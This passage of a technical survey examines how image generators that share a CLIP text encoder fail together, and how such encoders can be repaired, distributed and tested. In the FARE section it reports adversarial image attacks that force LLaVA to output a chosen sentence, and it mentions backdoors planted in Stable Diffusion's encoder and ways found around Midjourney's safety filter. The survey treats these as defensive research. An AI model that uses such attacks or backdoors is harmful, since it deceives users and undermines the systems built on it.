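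Bommasani and colleagues' ratio measures the harm at issue in the exclusion objection. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job under any system, and a shared algorithm can change only which ten. They also deny that a rejected applicant will necessarily be rejected everywhere, since the second-best candidate at one firm becomes the best available candidate at the next. If nothing is known about the algorithms' rankings, any given candidate or group is as likely to miss out with one algorithm as with many.

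That last claim depends on not knowing how biased the available algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm placed some group at the bottom, a single shared algorithm would certainly exclude one group, while several algorithms with different biases might not. If no algorithm had such extreme bias, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could.

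They find arguments in both directions on control. Applicants have more reason to learn how to manipulate a single algorithm, but using many algorithms gives an advantage to people who can afford to send more applications.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several independent evaluations contain more information than one. In some models, firms in a market with many independent algorithms eventually hire only the best candidates. But real evaluators often share data and prejudices, so their errors are already correlated. Firms can also look for good candidates whom a shared algorithm has missed. Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2025 result by Kleinberg and colleagues that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, total welfare is always at least half of the best possible value.

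Another remedy is to combine many algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan compared a single noisy ranking, separate noisy rankings for each firm, and a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates. The shared average performed best because every decision drew on all the information, but this approach requires somebody to collect that information first. The separate rankings were a close second, and the single noisy ranking was worst.

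Monoculture may also lead people to stop trying alternatives. If a good option happens to do badly at first, everyone who sees the same results will avoid it, and nobody will learn that it is good. Hedden and Raghavan prove, for a simple model with two options, that separate groups are more likely to identify the better one over a long enough period. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but note that large platforms deliberately show some uncertain options to learn more about them.

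This concern applies to encoders too. If all developers had kept using CLIP because the best-known generators used it, they would have had little evidence about how well language models work in its place. Controlled comparisons such as Wang and colleagues' test of 12 encoders provide that evidence, but they are expensive, and many developers would rather someone else paid for them.

### Training systems whose errors do not coincide

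Cohen and colleagues ask whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely fail together. They define the conjunctive error as the event that all $k$ models are wrong about the same case $x$. If one model is wrong about that case with probability $q_x$, and each model learns from its own independent sample, the probability that all of them are wrong is

$$q_x^k.$$

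For a case with $q_x = 0.2$, three such models would all fail 0.8% of the time. The simplest remedy is therefore to train each model on a different part of the data, but each then has less data, so $q_x$ may rise.

If the models have to share a dataset, whether retraining helps depends on why they fail. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights. Training a model again on the same data will often help if it failed because of an unlucky choice, but not if it failed because the data contain nothing about the case.

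Cohen and colleagues prove that the second problem has no clever solution in general. Suppose a fraction $p$ of cases belong to a rare type. The chance that a sample of size $m$ contains none of them is $(1-p)^m$. With $m = 1/p$ this is about 37%, and reducing it to 1% takes a sample about 4.6 times as large. With a smaller sample, every model trained on it may well learn nothing about the same type of case.

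For failures that come from random choices, they use a property called replicability. A training method is replicable if, with the random choices held fixed, two different samples from the same source nearly always lead to the same predictions. It seems odd to prevent models from failing together by making training more consistent. But such a method depends very little on which sample it happens to receive, so most of the remaining errors come from the random choices, and those can differ between models. If predictions differ between samples with probability at most $\rho$, and $q_x$ is below one half, then with probability at least $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ the chance that all $k$ models fail is at most

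$$(2q_x + \sqrt{\rho})^k.$$

With $q_x = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and three models, this is 2.7%, compared with 0.1% for independent samples. Replicable training also needs far more data, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that dividing the data is usually better in practice.

They discuss shared pretrained models only briefly, but that part is the most relevant to text encoders. Let $q_{x,B}$ be the probability of failure on case $x$ when a system uses the pretrained model $B$. If $k$ systems share one randomly chosen model and otherwise fail independently, their joint failure rate satisfies

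$$\mathbb{E}_B\left[q_{x,B}^k\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}_B\left[q_{x,B}\right]\right)^k.$$

The right-hand side is the rate with a separate pretrained model for each system. Suppose an encoder has a 10% chance of missing a distinction completely, and a system fails on that distinction exactly when its encoder misses it. Three systems that share an encoder then have a 10% chance of all failing, compared with 0.1% for three systems whose separate encoders miss the distinction independently.

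The inequality compares one shared encoder with several independently trained encoders of the same average quality. It is consistent with the celebrity experiment, where the alternative to CLIP was training on a small dataset that all the models shared. It does not show that related encoders such as CLIP and OpenCLIP make independent errors. Cohen and colleagues studied yes-or-no predictions and left generative systems to future work.

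### What carries over to image generators

The arguments about hiring depend heavily on scarcity. A candidate can take only one job, so a firm that hires second has to choose from those who remain. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem relies on this constraint, which has no direct counterpart for image generators, because one system's picture of a table with a few cups does not prevent another system from drawing the same thing.

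The main defence of monoculture also depends on scarcity. When an algorithm wrongly rejects a candidate, somebody else gets the job, so the number of people hired stays the same. Image generation has no such offset, because nobody gets a better picture when every generator fails to draw a kitchen without a refrigerator. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the defence doesn't hold in other situations without scarcity, such as film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably leave more people without an award. Lending is closer to hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

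Competition may reduce the problem. Hedden and Raghavan argue that producers of generative content have a reason to differ from their competitors, and a developer whose system handles negation well could win customers from those whose systems do not. But two generators can differ greatly in style and still make the same mistakes.

Joint failure still matters to anyone who can try more than one system. Suppose three generators with separate encoders each fail on 20% of prompts, independently of each other. Switching to a better shared encoder would reduce each generator's failure rate to 8%, but all three would then fail on the same prompts. This helps someone who uses only one generator, but someone who tries all three would fail to get a correct picture 8% of the time instead of 0.8%. A more accurate shared component can therefore leave some users worse off even without scarcity, provided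 they can recognise a correct picture.

Most users will generate another picture before switching systems. Another attempt helps if the first failure came from the random starting noise, just as retraining a model helps if its failure came from an unlucky random choice. If two prompts share an embedding but the generator draws each meaning half the time, four attempts will include at least one correct picture about 94% of the time. If the generator always draws many cups, more attempts at "a few cups" will never help, and another generator with the same encoder may well do no better.

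When a prompt fails, switching to a generator with a different encoder offers a better chance of success, but DeepFloyd's failures on prompts chosen for CLIP show that its errors may not be independent of those in CLIP-based generators. Systems such as Midjourney don't disclose their encoder, so users can't know in advance whether switching to one gives them an independent attempt.

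## Repairing a shared encoder after release

A user can get around one failed prompt by switching to another generator. Correcting the encoder would help users of every generator built on it, if those generators still work with the corrected version. Tong and colleagues expected that most would stop working and that developers would have to retrain them.

### The case for retraining

A generator is trained on one particular set of embeddings, so a repair that changes them may require retraining the generator. If "a few cups" and "many cups" share an embedding, for example, a repair has to move at least one of them, but it can leave the embedding of "a red bicycle" where it is. Whether the generator needs retraining depends on how much the repair disturbs the embeddings that already work, and on whether the generator produces correct output from the ones that move.

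In the worst case, a new encoder passes every test of CLIP itself and is useless to every existing generator. Suppose a developer multiplies all of CLIP's embeddings, for text and images alike, by the same rotation matrix $R$. A rotation preserves lengths and angles because $R^{\top}R = I$, so for any text embedding $u$ and image embedding $v$,

$$\cos(Ru, Rv) = \frac{u^{\top}R^{\top}Rv}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \cos(u,v).$$

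Every CLIP score and every search ranking based on those scores stays the same. However, a generator trained on $u$ now receives $Ru$. Its cross-attention layers compute keys as $W_K R u$ instead of $W_K u$, although $W_K$ was fitted to the original directions. The first Stable Diffusion uses 768-dimensional text vectors, and a random rotation in that many dimensions usually makes a vector nearly perpendicular to the original. The cosine between the two is within 0.07 of zero about 95% of the time, so the pictures would have little to do with the prompts.

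Such a change is even easier to miss with Stable Diffusion because it uses token embeddings. CLIP computes its pooled embedding by multiplying the end marker's vector $h$ by a projection matrix $P$. If the developer rotates all the token embeddings by a matrix $R$ and replaces $P$ with $PR^{\top}$, the pooled embedding is still $PR^{\top}Rh = Ph$, so tests that use only pooled embeddings would find no difference.

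CLIP scores therefore cannot show whether a new encoder will work in an existing generator. Even this extreme change does not require retraining, because anyone with both encoders could undo the rotation by inserting $R^{\top}$ between the new encoder and the generator. They could calculate that matrix from the old and new embeddings of a few hundred varied prompts, without generating any images.

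A real repair is harder to accommodate because it separates prompts whose embeddings used to collide. An adapter trained only to reproduce the old embeddings would merge those prompts again. Keeping the benefit of the repair requires either training the adapter on correct pictures or choosing new embeddings that the generator can already use.

### An encoder trained to stay close to the original

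In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) repaired CLIP's image encoder while keeping its embeddings close to the old ones. They wanted to protect vision-language models that use CLIP to process images. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet change its embedding enough to control what the model writes about it.

Their method, FARE, minimises

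$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

$x$ is an ordinary image, $\phi_{\text{old}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. The altered image $z$ can differ from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any colour value. At each step, the training program searches for the alteration that moves the embedding furthest, then adjusts the new encoder to bring that embedding back to the old encoder's embedding of $x$. Because $z$ can equal $x$, the loss also keeps the embeddings of ordinary images in place. Training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP, or roughly six processor-days.

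Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoder into two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, without retraining anything else. The table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. Attack sizes are in steps on the usual 255-step colour scale. TeCoA is an earlier repair by Mao and colleagues that trains the encoder to classify altered images correctly, without trying to preserve its original embeddings.

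| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary images | Attack of 2 steps | Attack of 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| FARE, trained on 2 steps | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained on 4 steps | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| TeCoA, trained on 2 steps | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| TeCoA, trained on 4 steps | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |

On ordinary images, LLaVA lost 5.1 points with the milder FARE encoder and 14.6 with the matching TeCoA encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. TeCoA's training uses only ImageNet category names, which can distort the embeddings of everything else. Its training loss also depends only on cosine similarity, so multiplying each image's embedding by a different positive number would not change the loss. LLaVA uses the embeddings without normalizing their length, so this rescaling would disrupt its output much as a rotation would.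 The comparison does not show how much each reason contributed.

Keeping the image embeddings in place also protects CLIP's scores, which are cosines between image and text embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this cosine can change by at most twice the distance the image embedding has moved, divided by that embedding's length. Preserving the cosines doesn't guarantee that the embeddings stay in place, because rotating all the image and text embeddings together can move every vector without changing any cosine.

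In another test, an attacker tried to make LLaVA output a particular sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at both attack sizes. Three succeeded at the larger size with the milder FARE encoder, and none succeeded with the stronger one.

The repair reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. Across 13 classification tests, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.0% with the milder version and 61.1% with the stronger one. On one collection of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4% and 18.3%, respectively. A developer whose product sorts satellite images would have good reason to keep the old encoder, even though the average loss is modest. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object was present in a picture, and its score on a test of this fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with the milder version.

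The experiment also provides evidence about how weaknesses spread. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use different language models but the same CLIP image encoder. Photographs altered to fool OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5. With the milder FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same photographs. Replacing the shared encoder therefore stopped these attacks from transferring between the two systems, but attacks designed for the new encoder still reduced LLaVA's score to 31.0.

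An image generator uses CLIP's text encoder, which FARE leaves unchanged. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned text encoders to resist misleading changes in wording. They report that diffusion models with the new encoders generate better images when prompts contain such changes.

### A new text encoder in an existing image generator

In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tried to correct CLIP's tendency to rely on the start of a caption. An earlier variant, Long-CLIP, had a higher length limit of 248 tokens and was fine-tuned on long captions. But long captions usually begin with a sentence that summarises the picture, so the model could learn to match images to that sentence and make little use of the rest.

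DeBias-CLIP has the same architecture as Long-CLIP and is trained on the same 1.2 million images. Each image comes with its full caption and a second one that leaves out the opening sentence. To make the second caption, the training program picks some of the remaining sentences at random and puts blank tokens in front of them, which forces the encoder to use words at later positions.

The largest version ranked the right image first in 95.2% of searches using long descriptions of city scenes, compared with 86.0% for Long-CLIP and 56.1% for the original CLIP. It also beat both models on COCO's short captions.

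Lavoie and colleagues then replaced the CLIP text encoder in SDXL, generated pictures from 1,000 long captions, and compared them with the photographs that the captions described. DeBias-CLIP scored 0.528 on a measure of visual similarity, and Long-CLIP scored 0.515. FID, where lower is better, was 0.317 for DeBias-CLIP and 0.335 for Long-CLIP (on a different scale from the values around 20 typical of such systems). They showed results for the original CLIP only in selected examples, where it missed details such as the colours of two dinosaurs.

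These figures show a small advantage over another modified encoder, but not whether SDXL works better or worse overall than it did with the encoder it was trained with. Lavoie and colleagues call their model a drop-in replacement for Long-CLIP, a narrower claim than a drop-in replacement for CLIP. Mila, the Quebec research institute involved in the work, leaves out that qualification in its article *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*.

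Still, the examples are recognisable pictures with many of the requested details, so SDXL could use embeddings from an encoder that had changed considerably. Several features of the experiment probably helped. Fine-tuning started from CLIP's own weights, changed them slowly, and left the vectors for the first 20 positions unchanged. SDXL also has two CLIP-type encoders, so if the researchers replaced only one, the other still supplied embeddings in the form SDXL was trained on.

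The swap did not fix the problems that Tong and colleagues had found. Lavoie and colleagues report that all the CLIP models they tried, including their own, were still poor at distinguishing left from right, representing exact numbers and matching attributes to objects. Given a caption describing an orange dinosaur holding a blue toothbrush, SDXL with DeBias-CLIP drew a blue dinosaur.

### Redirecting a prompt and adding a distinction

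FARE works in existing systems because it redirects an input to an embedding that the rest of the system can already handle. The altered photograph gets roughly the same embedding as the original, which LLaVA can already describe. For the same reason, the backdoors that Struppek and colleagues planted in Stable Diffusion's encoder worked without retraining the rest of the system. A helpful change to a text encoder would give "a few cups" the embedding of "three cups", if the generator draws three cups reliably.

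DeBias-CLIP probably benefits from something similar. SDXL can draw a green traffic light from a short prompt. When the light is mentioned at the end of a long paragraph, the encoder only has to represent it in a form that the generator can already use from shorter prompts.

It is harder to add a distinction that the generator has never learned. Suppose "a few cups" and "many cups" both used to have the embedding $u$, and a repaired encoder gives them $u + \delta$ and $u - \delta$. The generator's keys then change by $W_K\delta$ in opposite directions. During training, each example changes $W_K$ by a multiple of

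$$g\,u_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ is a token embedding and $g$ depends on the error. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to every embedding that came up in training, then $u_i^{\top}\delta = 0$ and these updates never change $W_K\delta$. It keeps the value it had from the random starting weights. Optimisers used in practice rescale the updates and can change this value, but they still have no examples from which to learn that $\delta$ means "few". The generator might ignore the new distinction or respond to it in some arbitrary way.

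This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared the two kinds of repair directly. The two kinds can also overlap. A developer could choose $\delta$ to match a difference that the generator already draws correctly, such as the one between "two cups" and "ten cups". The repair would then amount to redirection, even though the encoder had gained a distinction. Success depends on whether any embedding would make the existing generator draw the right picture. For large numbers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, such an embedding may be hard to find, since Yue and Vance found that the generator did not use numbers its encoder had represented fairly well.

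The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. In *TIE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) slightly rotated the embeddings of individual words without changing their length. Rotating them towards the average direction of CLIP's embeddings raised the rate of missing objects and attributes from 27.3% to 35.7%, while rotating them away from it lowered the rate to 22.3%. Random rotations of the same size had almost no effect. A repair could therefore move many embeddings slightly without harm, while an equally small change in a sensitive direction damages the pictures.

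### Repairs made for one generator

In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested whether better embeddings could improve a generator's pictures while its weights stayed frozen. They collected good pictures for prompts such as "a red book and a yellow table", then adjusted CLIP's embedding of each prompt to reduce Stable Diffusion 1.4's usual training loss on those pictures.

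A vision-language model scored the results by answering questions about each picture, such as whether the book is red. With the adjusted embeddings, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colours, from 0.43 to 0.73 for textures and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shapes. So for many prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets wrong, there is an embedding that makes it draw the right picture without retraining.

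The result is less informative about how to repair an encoder. The researchers fitted each embedding, which has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, to pictures of one prompt, whereas an encoder would have to work out an equally good embedding from the words alone. The researchers also chose the pictures by the same automatic score they used to measure the improvement.

Their practical repair, WiCLP, is a single linear layer between the encoder and the generator. It computes a new embedding for each token from the old embeddings of that token and its $s$ neighbours on either side:

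$$c_i' = W^{\top}\left[c_{i-s}, \ldots, c_{i+s}\right] + b.$$

Zarei and colleagues trained only $W$ and $b$. For training data, they used existing generators to produce 210 candidate images for each prompt and kept the 30 with the highest scores. Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projection cannot fix CLIP's shared space does not rule out this kind of repair, because a generator does not rely on cosine similarity.

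Hong and colleagues' method, TIE, needs no training. A language-processing program first identifies which adjective belongs to which noun. TIE then strengthens the embeddings of words that the picture is likely to omit. Finally, it moves the embeddings of each adjective and its noun closer together and moves those of unrelated words apart. For an adjective $c_i$ and its noun $c_j$, the new vectors are

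$$\tilde{c}_i = (1-\alpha)c_i + \alpha c_j, \qquad \tilde{c}_j = (1-\alpha)c_j + \alpha c_i.$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is larger when the first layer of CLIP's text encoder shows little attention between the two words. For unrelated words, TIE reverses the signs so that the vectors move apart.

Both groups used prompts from the same benchmark and the same kind of automatic score. The table gives scores before and after each repair. The WiCLP results for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α (which uses T5) are for adapters trained on pictures from newer generators.

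| Repair | Generator | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCLP | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.377 → 0.538 | 0.416 → 0.567 | 0.358 → 0.453 |
| WiCLP | Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.507 → 0.650 | 0.492 → 0.604 | 0.422 → 0.482 |
| WiCLP | SDXL | 0.577 → 0.780 | 0.522 → 0.656 | 0.467 → 0.517 |
| WiCLP | PixArt-α | 0.388 → 0.529 | 0.456 → 0.554 | 0.409 → 0.436 |
| WiCLP | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.816 → 0.821 | 0.730 → 0.749 | 0.585 → 0.596 |
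| TIE | SDXL | 0.594 → 0.700 | 0.596 → 0.670 | 0.507 → 0.563 |
| TIE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.784 → 0.794 | 0.746 → 0.760 | 0.593 → 0.612 |
| TIE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.777 → 0.783 | 0.752 → 0.755 | 0.612 → 0.619 |

Both repairs help the older Stable Diffusion models and SDXL much more than the newer ones. The newer models' high starting scores partly explain this for colour, but not for shape, where Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 had much room to improve and gained no more than 0.02. These generators also use T5, so they may depend less on CLIP's embeddings. The gain on PixArt-α shows that an adapter can help a generator that uses T5, so WiCLP is probably not just a repair of defects specific to CLIP. It may work partly by compensating for how a generator processes its input.

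For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the adapter improved colour about two fifths as much as individually adjusted embeddings had. Fine-tuning the entire text encoder for this generator was slightly less effective than the adapter, scoring 0.517. Zarei and colleagues also tried to correct CLIP's internal attention directly, by discouraging a word like "car" from drawing on another object's adjective, but this raised the colour score by only 2.93%.

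Human raters saw a smaller difference than the scores suggest. When they compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without WiCLP, they preferred the repaired version in 51.9% of cases and the original in 34.6%, and rated the rest equal.

WiCLP worsened FID on everyday captions from 24.33 to 25.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 23.27 to 27.40 for Stable Diffusion 2, although Zarei and colleagues say in their abstract that it does not harm FID. They had switched the adapter on only in the earliest, noisiest part of generation to limit the damage. They also left spatial relations and numbers largely unexplored. TIE improved spatial relations slightly on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but the score fell from 0.661 to 0.659 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

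### An adapter for each system or a new generator

With 768-dimensional embeddings and one neighbour on either side, an adapter like WiCLP would have about 1.8 million parameters, or 0.2% as many as a generator with 870 million. Training the adapter saves less computation than this suggests, because the program still has to run the full generator on every example and trace the error back through it. Most of the saving comes from needing far fewer examples than the original training did.

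Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 6,250 processor-days. Completely retraining a hundred systems of that size after a repair to CLIP would take 625,000 processor-days, about 200 times as many as training CLIP itself. Developers can instead continue training an existing generator. Zarei and colleagues compared WiCLP with GORS, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2 itself on selected pictures. GORS scored 0.641 for colour and WiCLP 0.650, and GORS had the worse FID, at 30.54. For this kind of error, changing the generator had no clear advantage over using an adapter.

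TIE needs no training, but it makes every picture slower to generate. It raised the time per picture from 9.82 to 11.86 seconds on SDXL, an increase of 21%, and by 1% and 10% on the two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. At two extra seconds per SDXL picture, TIE would use 6,250 processor-days after about 265 million pictures. This figure is only a rough guide because the processors and generators in the comparison differ. Such a repair is probably cheap for an individual or a small company, but a very large service might save money by training its model again.

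Either way, someone has to repair each system separately. An adapter trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fits the way that generator uses embeddings, so there is no reason to expect it to work in SDXL. The adapter's developer needs access to the generator's weights, suitable training pictures, and tests of both the repaired errors and ordinary prompts. For a closed system, only the company that owns it can do this. Tong and colleagues were therefore right that correcting CLIP alone would leave much work downstream, although that work is often much less than retraining.

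### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also leave the encoder and generator unchanged and have a language model rewrite each prompt. For example, the language model can replace "a kitchen without a refrigerator" with a description of a stove, a sink and a bare wall, omitting the word "refrigerator" because it would make the generator draw one.

Rewriting a prompt can make a large difference when it doesn't resemble the captions a generator learned from, as Zeng and colleagues found when they expanded short prompts. But DALL-E 3 failed on most of Tong and colleagues' prompts, even though their tests probably included rewriting, since OpenAI's products rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 by default.

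Using a language model to rewrite prompts won't help if the generator cannot draw what the new wording describes. Rewriting can also narrow what the user asked for. A prompt for "a non-red cup" allows any other colour, but if the language model always changes it to "a blue cup", the user will get only blue cups. Each picture satisfies the request, so a test that checks for red cups would not reveal the problem.

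The language model is another shared component. If many developers use the same one, their systems will share its habits and mistakes, such as always reading "a few" as three. But developers can inspect the rewritten prompt, which is much easier to understand than an embedding, and they can change the rewriter without changing the generator.

### Why a good repair may not spread

Suppose OpenAI published a corrected CLIP that worked in every existing generator. Most copies already in use would stay as they are.

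A program that downloads a model from Hugging Face can request an exact version of the model's files and keep using it, whatever the owner publishes later. Developers have good reasons to pin a version this way, since an unexpected update could contain harmful code or, like the rotated CLIP, make the generator useless. But pinning also blocks a good update until the developer hears about it, tests it and changes the version number.

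Many systems never check OpenAI's page, because they use a copy of CLIP that came bundled with a generator or that somebody else repackaged. Each copy needs a separate update, and some belong to hobbyists or companies that stopped maintaining them years ago.

Even developers who know about a repair may decide against using it. Schlarmann and colleagues observe that most users won't accept worse performance on ordinary inputs for better protection, and their own repair worsens that performance. Researchers may also prefer to keep the old encoder for evaluation, because they use CLIP scores to compare new generators with old ones, and a new encoder would change those scores.

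Hosted systems are easier to repair than open models, which nobody can withdraw from the computers that already have them. When Tong and colleagues found ways around Midjourney's safety filter, they pointed out that the company could update its model and withdraw the old version. Everyone who uses the service then gets the new version at once.

A new encoder also does not change training data that CLIP has already filtered. LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B by using CLIP to score how well images from the web matched their captions and discarding pairs that scored below a threshold (0.28 for English captions). If CLIP could not distinguish "few" from "many", the filter would have kept pictures of many cups captioned "a few cups". Correcting a generator trained on such pairs would require filtering the original web data again with a better model and then retraining the generator.

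### What happened after LAION-5B was cleaned

The LAION-5B dataset later needed correcting after others had already copied it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION took it offline and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. LAION also provided information that let others remove the same material from their own copies.

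This defect is very different from a collision between embeddings, and removing about two thousand of more than five billion links would hardly change how an encoder represents cups. But the case shows that correcting a widely used resource does not change the models already trained on it. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 still contain an OpenCLIP encoder trained on part of the original collection. Re-LAION-5B also kept the results of the original CLIP filtering, because LAION removed links from the existing list and did not reconsider the pairs it had discarded earlier.

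Besides asking for clean data, the Stanford researchers had recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless those models had safety measures. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in the same week as LAION's new release. Other users uploaded it again, which probably explains why copies appear in Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created over the following year.

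## Testing a component before other systems are built on it

Because nobody can recall every copy of a released encoder, Tong and colleagues recommended testing encoders more rigorously before other developers build on them. The surest test is to train a generator with the encoder and look at the pictures it produces, but this can take days or weeks per encoder. The text-only benchmark that Li and colleagues built for GRAN-TED is much faster.

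### How TED-6K works

The benchmark, TED-6K, has 6,641 cases. Li and colleagues took pictures and video clips from four existing collections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write a detailed caption for each. Gemini then wrote one true statement about each caption and several false ones that changed the true one slightly, for example by reversing a relation or swapping attributes. Human annotators checked that the true statement matched the caption and that the false ones were easy to confuse with the true one. The statements cover actions, events, spatial relations, order in time, adjectives, adverbs, quantities, references such as pronouns, and text in the picture.

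An encoder passes a case if it represents the caption as more similar to the true statement than to any of the false ones. Most generators read token embeddings, so a comparison of pooled embeddings would test something they don't use. Li and colleagues therefore added a small network, the aggregator, that reads the whole sequence much as a generator would. It places one extra trainable vector $c$ in front of the token embeddings $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ and passes them all through two self-attention layers, where each position can take in information from every other. The final state of the extra vector represents the text:

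$$a(x) = A\left([c, h_1, \ldots, h_n]\right)_{c}.$$

The program then compares $a(\text{caption})$ with $a(\text{statement})$ for each statement.

Each encoder stays frozen and gets its own aggregator. The aggregator trains on 500,000 pairs of captions that describe the same picture or clip in different words. It learns to match the two captions in each pair using a contrastive loss like CLIP's.

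Changing how the test processes the embeddings can reverse its result. When Li and colleagues averaged the token embeddings, UMT5-XXL scored 50.6% and Qwen3-8B 39.2%. With the aggregator, UMT5-XXL scored 44.7% and Qwen3-8B 53.6%. The generated pictures matched the aggregator's ranking, since the generator trained with Qwen3-8B did much better.

To see how well the scores predict generation quality, they trained an image generator from scratch with each of eight encoder settings. For video, they replaced the encoder in a finished generator, Wan 2.1, reset the layers that read the text, and trained the generator for another 20,000 steps. The table gives scores on GenAI-Bench, where a vision-language model judges how well the output matches the prompt.

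| Encoder and layers used | TED-6K | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMT5-XXL, last layer | 44.60 | 54.67 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, last layer | 53.05 | 71.15 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, last layer | 53.62 | 72.42 | 65.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 54.52 | 71.56 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B, last layer | 55.31 | 74.46 | 68.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, last layer | 55.37 | – | 70.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all layers | 55.99 | 75.51 | – |
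| Qwen3-VL-8B, all layers | 56.81 | 76.17 | 77.94 |
| GRAN-TED | 57.42 | 77.41 | 80.33 |

The correlation with TED-6K is 0.992 for images and 0.974 for video. With a second automatic judge for each medium, it is 0.978 for images and 0.987 for video.

These correlations are very high, but they are based on only a few points. UMT5-XXL is far below the rest on both measures, and one such point can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Without it, the two correlations for images fall to about 0.96 and 0.85. With only seven points, the 95% confidence interval for the lower one runs from about 0.26 to 0.98. The points are also closely related, because five of the eight image settings and four of the five video settings use a Qwen model or GRAN-TED, which is a fine-tuned Qwen model. None of the settings uses CLIP.

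TED-6K can therefore separate a poor encoder from a good one, at least among language models. It is less reliable for small differences. Gemma 3 beat Qwen3-8B by 0.9 points on TED-6K, but the pictures generated with it scored 0.9 points lower.

The main advantage of testing a component first is speed. In Li and colleagues' setup, an evaluation takes about 4 minutes, while training an image generator takes about 50 hours, roughly 750 times as long.

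### What the benchmark leaves out

TED-6K has no category for negation or absence, so an encoder could treat "with" and "without" alike and still score well. Yet negation gave the highest similarities of any pattern that MultiMon found in CLIP. The correlations also apply only to the total score, so there is no evidence yet that a low score for quantities predicts pictures with the wrong number of objects. The total can also hide losses in individual categories. The fine-tuning that produced GRAN-TED raised the score for order in time by 2.67 points but lowered the score for adverbs by 1.98.

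A wrong answer is also only weak evidence that the encoder has lost information. The aggregator learns from captions of different pictures, which it can mostly tell apart without detecting small differences in wording. The same weakness probably made CLIP insensitive to word order. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions about the captions directly, it got 97.9% right. That task lets the model use its full reasoning ability, so the two scores are not equivalent, but the model clearly could tell most of the true statements from the false ones.

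A text-only test does not cover CLIP's image features, its image-text score or errors the generator makes by itself. Li and colleagues did not test 3D systems. If developers start to train encoders with TED-6K in mind, scores could rise without the pictures improving. A hidden set of test cases would help prevent this.

### A test plan for one release

Suppose a laboratory has trained a text encoder with a matching image encoder and wants to publish them as a successor to CLIP. The table gives a possible test plan. Nobody has carried out the whole plan, and some steps are much better supported by evidence than others.

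| Step | What the laboratory does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Search for erroneous agreement | Runs a search like MultiMon's, then trains linear probes on the distinctions that look weak | Tried on CLIP; the search also on T5 |
| Test each interface | Tests text features, image features and image-text scores separately | Tried with planted backdoors; a proposal for ordinary defects |
| Train reference generators | Trains small image, video and 3D generators with the new encoder | Tried for images and video; a proposal for 3D |
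| Compare with an unrelated encoder | Trains the same generators with another encoder and gives both the same prompts | Encoder swaps tried; the choice of prompts described below is a proposal |
| Check weights and provenance | Uses a safe file format, publishes checksums and data sources, runs backdoor detectors | Expert advice; partial evidence for detectors |
| Repeat for each version | Compares old and new versions case by case | Evidence that corrections can cause new errors; routine retesting is a proposal |

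The laboratory should begin the search by measuring how similar unrelated captions are in its own encoder, because a threshold of 0.88 taken from CLIP may not be meaningful there. It also needs prompts suited to each medium, such as "a wind turbine at rest" for video or "a mug with its handle at the back" for 3D. The number of prompts limits what it can conclude. If it tests 100 pairs of one kind and finds no failures, the true failure rate for such pairs could still be about 3%.

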